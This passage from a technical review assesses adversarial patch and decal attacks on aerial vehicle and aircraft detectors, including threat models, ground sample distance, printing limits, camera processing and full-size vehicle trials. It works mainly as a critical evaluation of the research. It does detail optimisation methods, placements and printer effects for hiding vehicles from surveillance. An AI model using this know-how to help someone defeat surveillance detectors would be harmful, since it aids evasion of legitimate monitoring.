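An old rule of computer security is that a system shouldn't depend on the secrecy of its design, because secrets leak. For printed patches, a single leak could do a lot of damage, since one person with the detector's parameters can optimise a pattern that any number of people can print. Secrecy is still useful, however. Apruzzese and colleagues describe the purpose of security as increasing the resources an attacker needs, and having to steal a model first increases them substantially. The owner can increase them further by retraining or replacing the model, so that the stolen copy goes out of date.

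The third premise is that extra knowledge never makes an attacker weaker, since they can always ignore it. This is true only if the attackers being compared have the same goal and physical capabilities. In Lian and colleagues' benchmark, a white-box patch on the aircraft left YOLOv5n with 83.9 per cent of its average precision, while one placed beside the aircraft left it with 39.4 per cent. Testing only the patch on the aircraft would therefore have underestimated the threat from an attacker who can place one beside it.

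The weak point is a premise that often goes unstated, namely that the white-box attack in a given experiment is close to the best one possible. Call the success rate of the best patch that exists for a given detector, camera and patch size $S^*$. Let $\hat{S}_{\text{white}}$ be the rate that a white-box experiment achieved and $S_{\text{transfer}}$ the rate for a transferred patch. Then

$$\hat{S}_{\text{white}} \le S^* \qquad \text{and} \qquad S_{\text{transfer}} \le S^*$$

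Both inequalities are true by definition, but together they do not determine which of the two measured rates is higher. Calling a white-box result an "upper bound" on weaker attacks assumes that the optimiser found the best patch, or one very close to it.

In one clear counterexample from the benchmark, seven of the nine patches transferred to YOLOv5n did more damage than the patch made on YOLOv5n itself. The optimisation evidently went badly, since knowing the detector can't be a handicap. The same method at a different patch resolution brought YOLOv5n down to 77.5 per cent instead of 83.9, and an older method, from Thys and colleagues, brought it down to 77.2. Neither matched the 75.4 per cent achieved by a patch made on YOLOv3. The white-box patch was the most harmful one for eight of the ten detectors when patches were placed on the aircraft, but for only five when they were placed beside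 it.

A failed white-box attack is therefore evidence about weaker attackers only if there is good reason to think the optimisation was thorough. Otherwise, the owner of YOLOv5n might conclude from the small white-box effect that the detector was fairly robust, and then have it fooled by somebody with no access to it. A failed run in Shrestha, Mahima and Perera's study of decals could have misled its readers in a similar way. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2024), a review of attacks that lack inside access, makes the related point that some attacks reach notably higher success rates when the comparison accounts for how long each one runs on the attacker's own machine. Researchers who want to claim a worst case could run several optimisers from several starting points, include patches transferred from other models, and report the most harmful result. This would still give only a lower limit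 on $S^*$, but a more credible one.

A successful white-box attack proves that a harmful pattern exists for that detector under the test conditions, and an owner may reasonably want to fix the problem regardless of who could exploit it. But it doesn't show how many people could find the pattern. Against the Swin Transformer, the white-box patch did 15 points more damage than noise, while patches transferred from other models did between 3 and 10 points more, so much of the damage depended on having access to the model.

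### Whether real attackers use gradients

The worst-case argument deliberately leaves out how likely an attack is, which Apruzzese and colleagues think the field has neglected. In "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", they argue that people who attack machine-learning systems in practice generally do without gradients, the results of the backward calculation that patch optimisation relies on. Attackers instead guess, use simple tricks or bypass the model altogether.

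"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" examined all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that appeared at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 89 per cent tested only neural networks, 63 per cent concerned computer vision and 80 per cent ran their experiments on standard benchmarks. In a deployed system, the model is one component among several, and some inputs never reach it.

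Apruzzese's slides from the paper's 2023 presentation describe a search of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, which found no real incident based on adversarial examples or gradients. The team then obtained data from a security company whose detector looks for phishing pages, fake websites used to steal passwords. The detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 pages in July 2022 alone, and the paper reports a lack of evidence of adversarial examples against this system. It also quotes the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that the engineering for an attack costs more than the optimisation, because the attacker needs a tool that produces many varied attacks without an obvious signature.

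*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) later made a similar argument about software that detects intruders in network traffic. According to the paper, real attackers have no access to such a model's gradients, and the software isn't designed for outsiders to query. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) had already noted that it was unclear how the standard research threat model applied to vision systems in actual use.

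Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, take up the owner's side and ask when it is worth paying for a model that resists attacks. Such models are usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. Suppose the normal model has accuracy *A*, the resistant model loses *z* of that accuracy, and a share *p* of all inputs are attacks. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack on the normal model succeeds, and that the resistant model makes mistakes on attacked inputs only as often as on others. If all mistakes cost the same and training costs nothing, the two models break even when

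$$z = pA$$

With an accuracy of 95 per cent and one input in a hundred an attack, the resistant model has to be at least 94.05 per cent accurate to be worth using. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies shouldn't build one, though they acknowledge that a successful attack may cost far more than an ordinary mistake. That exception could well apply to surveillance. If the same formula allows an attack to cost *k* times as much as an ordinary mistake, the break-even point becomes

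$$z = \frac{kpA}{1 - p + kp}$$

If one input in 10,000 is an attack that does a hundred times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the result is almost the same as before, about 94.06 per cent. This is only an illustration, because a detector has no single accuracy figure. A worst-case experiment can show that attacks succeed, but it doesn't measure how often they occur (*p*) or how much more harm they do than ordinary mistakes (*k*), and nobody has published a credible figure for either in aerial surveillance.

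Another response is that attackers could do much the same thing without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file, tests each one and keeps the best. This is a fair reply to the literal claim in Apruzzese and colleagues' title, but it doesn't help the driver much, because the attacker still needs a copy of the model, query access to it or a similar model to test the changes on.

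It is also uncertain how far the evidence from phishing and spam applies here. Those attackers are numerous, work for money and leave security companies thousands of examples to study. People with a reason to hide a vehicle from aerial surveillance are probably fewer, and some may be armed forces with the means to recover a drone or recruit an insider. If their patches worked, the detector would miss the vehicle, and there might be no incident to record in a database. The absence of known cases is therefore decent evidence that printed patches are not a common nuisance, but weak evidence about what a capable state has tried.

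An earlier version of Raff and colleagues' paper (2023) examines a widely used list of cases described as real-world attacks and finds that many involved no malice or no unwilling victim. In some, academics attacked a working product to see whether it could be done. *FlyTrap* is a study of this kind. Its umbrella worked on all three commercial drones, but the people holding it were researchers who had bought the drones themselves.

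## What the attacker can and cannot control

Knowing the detector helps an attacker only if the pattern on the car roof survives in the image that reaches the software. The attacker chooses the pattern, its size, its material and where to put it. The camera's operator chooses the height, the lens, the time of day and how far from vertical the camera points. Neither controls the weather. The camera and the video link then process and compress the picture.

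The attacker's own choices also have limits. In their 2026 study of printed decals, Shrestha and colleagues require the decal to fit on a single flat panel of the vehicle, because one that stretches across a truck's cab, the gap behind it and the cargo bed can exist only in an edited picture.

### On the vehicle, beside it or underneath it

Woo and Lee compare three ways of placing patches for a car: a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 m on the roof, strips 3.2 m long and 20 cm wide around three sides, and similar strips on the left and right only. They pasted each arrangement into stored photographs taken from about 40 m up, and used random patterns as a control. The table gives the average objectness reduction rate (AORR), where higher means more harm, and the detector's mAP, which was 56.2 per cent without a patch.

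| Placement | AORR, optimised | AORR, random | mAP, optimised | mAP, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof | 72.6% | 29.1% | 6.0% | 20.0% |
| Three sides | 85.5% | 20.7% | 7.5% | 27.3% |
| Two sides | 67.4% | 15.7% | 10.9% | 39.7% |

The strips on three sides did the most harm by AORR, but the roof patch did the most by mAP. Woo and Lee attribute the loss of mAP mainly to the optimised patterns rather than to covering, but their figures don't support this for the roof, where the random patch accounts for 36 of the 50 points lost.

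The strips leave the car uncovered. Woo and Lee think the strips work by disturbing the surroundings that a detector also relies on, such as road texture and shadows. But the strips stay on the ground when the car drives off, and a small error in laying them changes their position relative to the car. Woo and Lee suggest this may be why the roof placement generally did better in Du and colleagues' outdoor trials.

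The attacker could also park the object on top of the patch. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023) designed this kind of attack for aircraft in *CBA* and call it a contextual background attack. They reasoned that larger and closer patches disrupt detection more, but that a large patch on an aircraft hides much of it. Their program starts with a photograph of a model aircraft and changes only the colours around the aircraft. During optimisation, it pastes the result beside real aircraft in stored images and lowers the detection scores of both the model and the real aircraft. The printed patch should therefore work for aircraft parked on or beside it.

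For the physical test, they photographed 18 model aircraft at 1:400 scale and ran 20 detectors on the pictures. Each figure below is a detector's mean confidence over the 18 aircraft, with scores under 0.2 counted as zero. The attacker has white-box access to the detector in each row. The patches on and beside the aircraft come from an earlier method that Lian and colleagues used in their 2022 benchmark.

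| Detector | No patch | On the aircraft | Beside it | As its background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.77 | 0 |
| YOLOv5n | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0 |
| RetinaNet | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0 |
| VarifocalNet | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.44 |

The background sheets hid every aircraft from ten of the twenty detectors. A sheet made using YOLOv5n also hid all 18 aircraft from seven other detectors, but one made using YOLOv2 only lowered YOLOv3's mean confidence from 0.90 with no patch to 0.88. In tests on stored images, a patch beside the aircraft harmed YOLOv5n far more than one on top of it. That advantage disappeared with printed patches, though the two tests use different measures.

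To check that the size of the sheet alone wasn't responsible, Lian and colleagues placed patches from the earlier method at the same position and size, and found that these hardly affected the detector. This control is useful, but they show the result in pictures and don't give a rate.

The scale is a bigger problem. A 36 m airliner shrinks to 9 cm, so an office printer can produce the sheet. A full-size sheet would cover about 1,300 square metres and be visible to anyone who looked at the picture. A camera one metre above the model also represents one at 400 m, but without the intervening air. The experiment is good evidence that detectors depend on an object's surroundings, but weak evidence that anyone could hide an airliner this way. If the attack did work at full size, it would suit someone who controls the parking place, such as an air force on its own base, rather than a driver.

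### Ground sample distance

The operator's choice of height and lens determines how many pixels the patch occupies. A camera's sensor is a grid of light-sensitive cells, one for each pixel. Suppose the camera points straight down from height *H*, each cell is *p* wide, and the lens has focal length *f*, which is roughly the distance between the lens and the sensor. Light from the ground crosses over inside the lens. This gives two triangles of the same shape, one between the lens and the cell and the other between the lens and the piece of ground that the cell sees. The ratio of width to distance is the same in both:

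$$\frac{g}{H} = \frac{p}{f} \qquad \text{so} \qquad g = \frac{pH}{f}$$

The ground sample distance, *g*, is the length on the ground covered by one pixel. Shrestha and colleagues simulate a camera much like that of a DJI Phantom 4 drone, with sensor cells 4.82 micrometres wide and a focal length of 3.43 mm. At an altitude of 40 m, *g* is 0.056 m, so a patch 2.0 m wide spans 2.0 / 0.056, or about 36 pixels. The same patch spans about 71 pixels from 20 m and about 24 from 60 m.

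The attacker controls much less in satellite images. At 0.30 m per pixel, roughly the resolution of the sharpest commercial satellite images, a 1.2 m patch is 4 pixels across. In the IKONOS images mentioned earlier, at about 1 m per pixel, it is about one pixel across, so the attacker can choose little more than its colour.

A longer focal length *f* can offset a greater height *H*, since doubling both leaves *g* unchanged. An attacker who can see the drone might estimate its height but would still have to guess the focal length.

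Tilting the camera makes things worse for a flat patch. At a nadir angle *θ* and the same height, the camera is further from the patch by a factor of 1/cos *θ*, which shrinks the patch in both directions. The camera also sees the patch at a slant, which shrinks it again along the line of sight. A patch of side *s* therefore measures

$$\frac{s\cos\theta}{g} \;\text{ by }\; \frac{s\cos^2\theta}{g}$$

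pixels, where *g* is the value for looking straight down. At 60 degrees the cosine is a half, so the patch that measured 36 by 36 pixels now measures about 18 by 9, an eighth of the area.

### Why fine detail doesn't reach the detector

The attacker designs the pattern as a grid of small coloured squares called texels. If a patch has *R* texels along a side of *s* metres, each texel is *s*/*R* metres wide. The number of texels that fit across one image pixel is then

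$$\rho = \frac{g}{s/R} = \frac{Rg}{s}$$

With 256 texels across 2.0 m and a ground sample distance of 0.056 m, *ρ* is 7.17, so each pixel averages the light from about 51 texels (7.17 squared). If the pattern alternates between red and green from one texel to the next, the camera records a muddy mixture of the two. For the 1.2 m patch in the satellite image, *ρ* is 64 and each pixel averages more than 4,000 texels.

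A repeating pattern needs at least two pixels per repeat to stay visible in the image, one for each colour. The patch that is 36 pixels wide can therefore show at most about 18 pairs of stripes, and the one in the satellite image can show two. Adding texels doesn't help, because it only raises *ρ*. The attacker has to make either the shapes or the whole patch bigger, and the vehicle's panels limit the size of the patch. Woo and Lee's 20 cm strips would be less than four pixels wide in the simulated camera's image at 40 m.

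Shrestha and colleagues build this limit into the optimisation by blurring the pattern according to *ρ*, so the program cannot rely on detail that the camera would lose. They also restrict the colours and add penalties that keep the decal smooth and close to an ordinary-looking design. Against one model, a 1.2 m patch succeeded in 4.2 per cent of views when the program could choose every colour freely, but in 0.1 per cent under all these restrictions. The number of values the program could adjust fell from 196,608 to 378. Much of what an attacker can do to a stored image evidently can't be done with a printed patch.

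### Planning for conditions nobody can choose

Attackers usually plan for unknown conditions by averaging over pictures, positions and distortions, as described earlier (expectation over transformation). However, a patch that works well on average can still fail completely under some conditions.

Simulating a wider range of conditions doesn't necessarily help the attacker. Woo and Lee added simulated brightening, darkening, snow, rain, fog and autumn colours to the optimisation. They conclude that this did not help and may have done harm, because the optimisation had to handle too many different appearances at once. For the roof patch, AORR fell from 72.6 to 53.8 per cent, which supports their conclusion. But the detector's mAP also fell, from 6.0 to 4.1 per cent, which means a stronger attack. The two measures conflict in the same way for all three placements, so the results don't settle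 whether weather training helps. The simulated weather alone, with no patch, reduced the detector's mAP from 56.2 to 34.2 per cent.

For printing, the standard approach is the non-printability score, which grows as the patch's colours move away from those on a list of printable ones. Woo and Lee's program minimises

$$L(P) = \max(\hat{S}) + \delta\,\mathrm{NPS}(P) + \gamma\,\mathrm{TV}(P)$$

where the first term is the detector's highest objectness score with patch *P* in the picture, NPS is the non-printability score and TV, for total variation, measures abrupt jumps between neighbouring texels. The weights *δ* and *γ* set how much each penalty matters. Because printability is only a penalty here, the program may accept an unprintable colour if it lowers the objectness score enough. The list of printable colours is also usually a generic one, and a particular printer may produce quite different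 colours.

The smoothness penalty works best at moderate strength. In Woo and Lee's tests of the strips on three sides, AORR was 33 per cent with no penalty, 81 per cent with a moderate one and 47 per cent with the heaviest, which made the patch almost uniform in colour. Lian and colleagues found a similar pattern with printed background sheets.

### One patch, six cameras

Software inside a camera turns the sensor's raw readings into a picture by filling in missing colours, removing noise and adjusting the contrast and white balance. Manufacturers do this differently. Wei, Wang and colleagues, in *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, photographed the same scenes with two cameras and four phones, taking 20 pictures per patch with each device. A patch made with the method of Thys and colleagues hid a person in 35 per cent of the Canon's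 pictures, 20 per cent of the Sony's and none of the iPhone's. With so few pictures per device, some of that spread may be due to chance.

Wei and colleagues then made a patch that allowed for the differences. They trained a network to imitate a camera's processing, then optimised the patch to hide the person and the processing settings to reveal the person again, in turn. The resulting patch succeeded in 90 to 100 per cent of the pictures on every device, compared with 55 to 85 per cent for a version made without the imitation network.

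Their tests on stored images barely support their other claim, that in-camera processing weakens patches and so acts as a natural defence. They tried eight optimised patches under four simulated processing settings, and in 31 of the 32 combinations the success rate was higher than with no simulated processing. A patch of random noise also did better with processing, so the processing may have made people harder to detect regardless of the patch's design.

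These were people photographed from the ground, and the differences between cameras could be larger or smaller from the air, where a patch occupies fewer pixels. Still, an attacker would clearly want to know about the camera. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) takes the opposite approach to Wei and colleagues, describing attacks that exploit slight differences in processing to target one type of camera. Woo and Lee don't mention the camera in their threat model.

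Video compression is another unknown. Common formats discard fine detail and store colour more coarsely than brightness, which is unlikely to help a pattern made of small coloured shapes. Neither Woo and Lee nor Shrestha and colleagues list compression among the changes they simulate.

### One decal at many heights and angles

Researchers can't hold the light and viewpoint constant outdoors, so Shrestha and colleagues tested their decal mainly in a simulated city, where they know the exact height and angle of every picture. The attacker has white-box access to SegFormer-B0, which labels every pixel of a picture, and to RetinaNet, a detector. Nine other models are transfer targets, including CLIPSeg, which looks for whatever the user describes in words. CLIPSeg is tested with three descriptions, so there are thirteen victim conditions in total. Shrestha and colleagues optimised a 2 m decal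 on seven vehicles seen from almost straight above and tested it on three others, a box truck and two pickups.

The table shows how often the decal succeeded against SegFormer-B0 in near-vertical views. The pixel widths follow from the formula for ground sample distance.

| Height | Width of the decal in pixels | Views | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 to 30 m | 75 to 47 | 68 | 69.1% |
| 30 to 40 m | 47 to 36 | 55 | 18.2% |
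| 40 to 50 m | 36 to 28 | 60 | 6.7% |
| 50 to 63 m | 28 to 23 | 55 | 3.6% |

The vehicle and the decal shrink together in the image as height increases, so the decal covers the same share of the vehicle at every height. An unoptimised decal of the same size had almost no effect at any height. The decline with height therefore comes from the optimised pattern, and lost detail is the obvious explanation. Averaging over conditions during optimisation did not prevent the decline, even though the images used came from the same range of heights.

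The success rate also fell as the nadir angle increased, from 28.9 per cent within 10 degrees of vertical to 7.4 per cent between 30 and 40 degrees. Beyond 60 degrees, the decal failed in all 80 views. Part of this decline may instead have occurred because the program had been given only views within 8 degrees of vertical. Time of day mattered less, with rates between 10.8 and 17.4 per cent.

These rates describe one simulated model, three vehicles and clear weather, with a stationary camera and so no motion blur. They don't establish 50 m as a safe height for drones in general, because a longer lens would shift every rate in the table to a greater height, and other models behaved differently.

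### Printer colours and the weak results against detectors

Shrestha and colleagues measured their printer's colours instead of relying on a generic list, by printing and scanning a chart of 216 colours. The median difference between the requested and printed colours was 14.4 units, on a scale where people can just about notice a difference of 1. The printed colours were also 46 per cent less saturated on average.

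They then optimised one version of the decal with generic colours and another with the measured ones, keeping the other seventeen settings the same, and ran each version from three random starting points. The table gives the mean success rates for some of the models, with an unoptimised decal of the same size as a control.

| Model | Generic colours | Measured colours | Unoptimised decal |
|---|---|---|---|
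| DeepLabv3 (labels pixels) | 65.5% | 77.5% | 17.3% |
| SegFormer-B0 (labels pixels, white-box) | 10.6% | 14.7% | 0.1% |
| CLIPSeg, looking for "a car" | 55.3% | 43.4% | 32.6% |
| RetinaNet (detector, white-box) | 5.4% | 5.1% | 3.4% |
| FCOS (detector) | 6.6% | 5.6% | 4.9% |
| YOLOv8n (detector) | 6.2% | 4.4% | 3.7% |

The printer's duller colours clearly strengthened the decal against three of the six models that label pixels with a fixed set of classes, although one would expect them to weaken it. They did weaken it against CLIPSeg and two of the four detectors. A single run had suggested that they helped against all six fixed-class models, which shows why runs should be repeated. Shrestha and colleagues made eleven further decals to find out why the colours had this effect. Neither saturation nor the number of colours explained it. Three random palettes that matched the printer's in number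 of colours, lightness and saturation gave success rates of 3.5, 11.3 and 13.6 per cent, so the particular hues evidently matter, for reasons that remain unknown. A study that ignores the printer could thus overstate or understate the threat, depending on the model.

The high figure for DeepLabv3 is misleading, because that model found the vehicle in only 678 of the 2,534 views without a decal. Covering part of the box truck's roof even helped SegFormer-B0, which tends to miss much of the truck's plain body. A grey square on the roof made the model's outline of the truck more accurate in 96 per cent of cases.

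The last three rows are the most relevant to aerial surveillance because they concern detectors. In those rows, the decal barely outperforms its control. The largest net success against any detector was 2.6 percentage points, and white-box access to RetinaNet gained the attacker about 2 points. In the successful examples that Shrestha and colleagues illustrate, RetinaNet's score for the vehicle dropped to between 0.42 and 0.49, so a user with a threshold of 0.4 instead of 0.5 would still have detected it.

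This is far below the 78 per cent success rate that Shrestha, Pathak and Viegas reported against the small YOLOv5. The two experiments differ in too many ways to identify the cause. They used different detectors and pictures, and the decal also had to meet the printing and blurring restrictions while working against two models at once. The optimisation may also have been weaker than it could have been, so these figures don't prove that the detectors are robust.

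### A patch for one picture and a patch for all of them

Some published pictures of patch attacks show a vehicle vanishing almost entirely from a model's output, well beyond the edges of the patch. Shrestha and colleagues' universal decal mostly removes only the part of the vehicle it covers. To find out whether their method was the reason, they took 24 near-vertical views and optimised a separate patch for each one, without the averaging or the simulated printing. They compared these with universal patches on the same views, using SegFormer-B0.

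| Patch | Success rate | Vehicle pixels lost outside the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Universal, printable colours | 41.7% | 3.0% |
| Universal, free choice of colours | 58.3% | 6.5% |
| Made for one view, printable colours | 100% | 26.2% |
| Made for one view, free choice of colours | 100% | 47.0% |

The method can evidently erase most of a vehicle in a single picture, but it can't find one pattern that does this for different vehicles, heights and positions. The printing restrictions also weaken the attack, but less than the need to handle this variation does.

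To use a patch made for a single view, an attacker would need to know in advance the exact picture the camera would take, including its height, angle and light. Shrestha and colleagues therefore call these results an upper bound rather than an attack. Their 24 views show only two pickups, but the gap is large enough to matter when reading other papers.

### A failed run that looked like robustness

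In another test, Shrestha and colleagues attacked two models that share their final layers but analyse the picture differently, one with ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, and the other with the Swin Transformer. With white-box access and identical settings, the patch for the ConvNeXt model succeeded in 12.5 per cent of views. The patch for the Swin model succeeded in 0.5 per cent, and the unoptimised decal in 0.3 per cent. From these results alone, one could conclude that the Swin design resists printed patches.

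The optimisation log suggested otherwise. The loss rose by 8 per cent over the Swin run but fell by 12 per cent over the ConvNeXt run.

A likely cause lies in the calculation that guides the colour changes. If the model assigns probability *q* to a pixel being part of a vehicle, the signal available to the program is proportional to

$$q(1-q)$$

This is 0.25 when the model is undecided and close to zero when it is nearly certain. For the median vehicle pixel outside the patch, it was about 0.01 in SegFormer-B0 and about 0.0003 in the Swin model, so the program was getting almost no information about which changes would help.

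Shrestha and colleagues rewrote the objective so that the signal no longer vanished, and also changed how the program chose among the printable colours. The Swin patch then achieved a net success of 5.6 percentage points and the ConvNeXt patch 15.2. Because they made both changes together, it isn't clear which mattered. Based on one run for each model, Swin still appears harder to attack, but it is not immune. Even the new ConvNeXt patch, transferred to the Swin model, had a net success of 3.2 points, more than the original white-box attack.

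### Printed decals on model cars

Shrestha and colleagues printed the decal with the measured colours and put it on two die-cast model vehicles. If a vehicle's size and the camera's distance from it shrink by the same factor, the vehicle occupies the same number of pixels, so a small model photographed from nearby can stand in for a full-size vehicle seen from a drone. A frame of printed markers was supposed to give the camera's position, but it was assembled incorrectly, so the researchers calculated the distance from the known length of each model, using the same geometry as for ground sample distance.

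They took 24 pairs of photographs, each with and without the decal from the same position, and ran RetinaNet on them. In 21 pairs the equivalent height fell within the simulated range of 19 to 63 m. RetinaNet found the vehicle without the decal in all 21, and it still found it with the decal. When an attack fails in all of *n* independent trials, the highest success rate compatible with that result at 95 per cent confidence is

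$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

which for 21 trials is 0.133. A decal that worked 12.1 per cent of the time, the near-vertical rate that Shrestha and colleagues quote from their simulation, would fail in all 21 trials about once in fifteen attempts. They therefore say only that they did not detect an effect, and estimate that settling the question would take about a hundred pairs.

The bound of 0.133 is probably too tight. The 21 pairs come from seven camera positions, and photographs from the same position are not fully independent. With seven independent trials, the bound would be 0.35. Three more pairs were taken from closer up, outside the height range. RetinaNet found the bare vehicle in two of them, and the decal hid it in one of those. Leaving these pairs out is defensible, since the bound is for a stated range of heights. Including them gives one success in 23 and a bound of about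 0.19, even if every pair counts as independent.

The choice of model matters at least as much. In simulation, the decal worked much better against SegFormer-B0 than against RetinaNet. But SegFormer-B0 outlined the model vehicles without the decal well enough for a test in only 5 of the 24 photographs, so the researchers could not use it. They tested the decal on RetinaNet instead, which it had hardly affected in simulation. A failure in 21 photographs is therefore about what one would expect, whether or not anything went wrong in printing.

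Shrestha and colleagues ask readers not to cite this bound as evidence about full-size vehicles outdoors. They took the photographs indoors and on a driveway, from nearly straight above, with the decal on a pickup's cargo bed. Scaling down preserves the number of pixels but not the surface finish of a real vehicle, the air between it and the camera, or the movement of a drone. They cite Woo and Lee as supporting their result, although Woo and Lee conclude that printed patches remain effective outdoors, based on figures they credit to Du and colleagues.

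## What trials with full-size vehicles found

Only two groups seem to have put printed patches on full-size vehicles, filmed them from the air and published original results, and they reached opposite conclusions. Du and colleagues concluded in 2021 that physical attacks are a realistic threat to aerial detectors. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* found no frame of video in which a printed patch worked, and therefore concluded in 2022 that the threat "may be overstated".

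Both groups had full copies of the detectors they attacked, so knowledge of the detector can't explain the disagreement. Their assumptions about the site, the height of the camera and the size of the patch in the image differed much more.

### Three cars on two sites

Du and colleagues attacked a YOLOv3 detector they had trained further on Cars Overhead With Context (COWC), a public collection of aerial photographs of cars. They filmed a side street from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 m up, and a car park with roughly 400 spaces from a drone at 60 m. They tested grey, white and blue cars, one of each, using paper roof patches and strips of the same sizes as Woo and Lee's.

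The table gives their side-street results as objectness score ratios (OSR), where a lower ratio means a stronger attack.

| Side street | Grey car | White car |
|---|---|---|
| Roof patch, car moving through sun and shade | 0.343 | 0.286 |
| Roof patch, parked in the sun | 0.251 | 0.285 |
| Roof patch, parked in the shade | 0.255 | 0.197 |
| Strips on the ground, parked in the sun | 0.429 | 0.748 |

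The car park trials used only roof patches. The ratio was 0.208 for the blue car, 0.509 for the grey car and 0.746 for the white car.

On the side street, the roof patches cut the scores by 66 to 80 per cent. The same design cut them by 71 per cent when Du and colleagues pasted it into stored photographs of the street, so printing it and filming it from 40 m apparently weakened it very little. The strips lost more of their effect, cutting scores by 81 per cent in the stored photographs but by an average of only 57 per cent on one car and 25 per cent on the other outdoors. The paper's example picture of the strips shows a car's score falling from 0.914 to 0.288, a cut of 68 per cent, which is larger than the average for either car.

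The car-park results are weaker and more varied, with cuts of 79, 49 and 25 per cent against 88 per cent in the digital test. The greater height may explain this, but so may the different camera and surroundings. The blue car also stood in the shade and the other two in the sun, so the effect of the car can't be separated from the effect of the light. In the side street, shade strengthened the patch on the white car but made no difference on the grey one, so those results don't resolve the question either.

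A patch with a ratio of 0.746 may not hide a car. If the car normally scores 0.9, as some of those in the car park did, it would still average 0.67 with the patch, well above the threshold of 0.5. At a ratio of 0.509 it would average 0.46, and the detector would miss it in many frames.

There is also little footage. The baseline for all eight results in the table is the side-street video without patches, which has 526 frames and lasts about 21 seconds. Du and colleagues nevertheless say their results show a "palpable threat" to satellite image processing. That goes well beyond what they tested, since a patch of this size would cover far fewer pixels in a satellite image.

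### The missing printed control

The outdoor trial had no plain or random sheet as a control. The paper's supplement doesn't include one either, only a demonstration video and some further digital results.

The random patterns that Du and colleagues pasted into stored photographs are still a useful rough guide. The figures below are percentage reductions in the objectness score.

| Site and patch | Random pattern, digital | Optimised pattern, digital | Optimised pattern, printed |
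|---|---|---|---|
| Side street, roof | 29% | 71% | 66 to 80% |
| Side street, strips | 22% | 81% | 25 and 57% |
| Car park, roof | 51% | 88% | 25, 49 and 79% |

For roof patches on the side street, every printed result showed a cut more than twice that from the random pattern, so plain paper probably doesn't account for all of it. In the car park, two of the three printed patches did no better than a random pattern did in the digital test, and the strips around the white car did only slightly better.

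The digital and printed columns measure slightly different things. The digital figures are average objectness reduction rates (AORR) over all the cars in the test photographs, including many that were not in the outdoor trial, while each printed figure comes from the OSR of a single car.

A printed random pattern might also have had less effect than one pasted in digitally. *ARMOR*, the 2026 defence paper that uses Du and colleagues' set-up, points out that a pasted patch is sharper than a printed one and behaves like a light source, whereas paper only reflects light. A printed pattern of random coloured specks would probably blur towards grey at 60 m.

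The figure of 51 per cent is not very stable either. When Du and colleagues added simulated weather to the car-park photographs, the random pattern cut the scores by 29 per cent. *ARMOR* reports a test of a similar YOLOv3 detector on drone images of a crowded car park. A random patch lowered mean confidence from 0.78 to 0.66, a cut of only 15 per cent, while the optimised patch lowered it to 0.04.

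The car-park trial therefore gives little evidence that the optimised pattern mattered for the grey and white cars, though it doesn't show that the pattern was useless. Testing a few more printed sheets of the same size would have done much to resolve this, and would have cost little compared with the drone flight.

### A Jeep in the desert

Hartnett and colleagues, most of them at the RAND Corporation, hired a drone photographer to film their Jeep as it carried patches around a property in the Mojave Desert. The drone followed the Jeep and recorded 22 videos, mostly from 400 ft (122 m), though in some it descended or swooped towards the vehicle. Bright sun caused glare, the Jeep threw up dust, and trees sometimes hid part of the vehicle.

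The researchers used four versions of Faster R-CNN. One had been trained only on ordinary photographs. They trained the other three further on satellite images from xView, on COWC, and on drone pictures of a military utility vehicle. They made each patch using one version and ran all four on every image, so the trial included both white-box and transfer attacks.

None of the combinations stopped the detectors from detecting the Jeep or produced the false boxes that the method usually causes. Every printout failed, although the group tried several sizes and printed on ordinary paper, matte paper and fabric.

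A failure this complete suggests an implementation mistake, and Hartnett and colleagues checked for one. They photographed the patches at close range with a phone, and the xView detector detected many objects that weren't there, but none in a photograph of a white wall. They also digitally pasted a patch into the desert images, and it worked. So the printed pattern could affect a detector, and the desert background did not prevent the attack. But the false detections did not appear in a phone picture of the Jeep with several patches attached.

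The white wall is a weak control because a detector trained on satellite images might report buildings and vehicles in a close-up of any busy, colourful poster. A print of random colours would have been a better comparison.

The detectors were also poor. The xView version had a mean average precision (mAP) of 0.05 on its own test images, compared with about 0.22 for the xView competition organisers' baseline model. The version without extra training scored zero on overhead images. In the desert, the xView version labelled the Jeep a "haul truck" in one frame and a "building" in another. Hartnett and colleagues deliberately chose lightly trained detectors because they thought many real users would do the same. That assumption is fair for some users, but the choice means the trial can't show how a patch would fare against a well-trained detector.

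The two trials also differed in how strictly they judged success. Du and colleagues measured how far each car's score fell, while Hartnett and colleagues looked for visible changes in what the detectors reported and present example frames rather than average scores with and without a patch. Hartnett and colleagues could easily have missed a patch that lowered the Jeep's score by 25 per cent, a cut that Du and colleagues list in their table as a successful attack. This difference may explain some of the disagreement, but it can't account for cuts of 70 or 80 per cent.

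### A 48-metre patch printed 1.2 metres wide

Hartnett and colleagues themselves suspect that size was the main reason for the failure. Their smaller patches measured 160 by 160 pixels. In the xView images each pixel covers 0.30 m of ground, so the patch made on those images represented a square with sides of

$$160 \times 0.30\ \text{m} = 48\ \text{m}$$

In the satellite images, the patch was roughly ten times as long as a car. The printed patch was 4 ft (1.2 m) wide, about one fortieth of that size, and covered part of a Jeep's roof.

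Flying lower can't correct this mismatch, because the Jeep grows in the picture along with the patch. The paper doesn't state the drone camera's field of view, but the one that Shrestha and colleagues simulate, 84 degrees, gives an idea of the numbers. From 122 m, a video frame 1,920 pixels wide would then have a ground sample distance of

$$\frac{2 \times 122 \times \tan 42^\circ}{1920} \approx 0.114\ \text{m}$$

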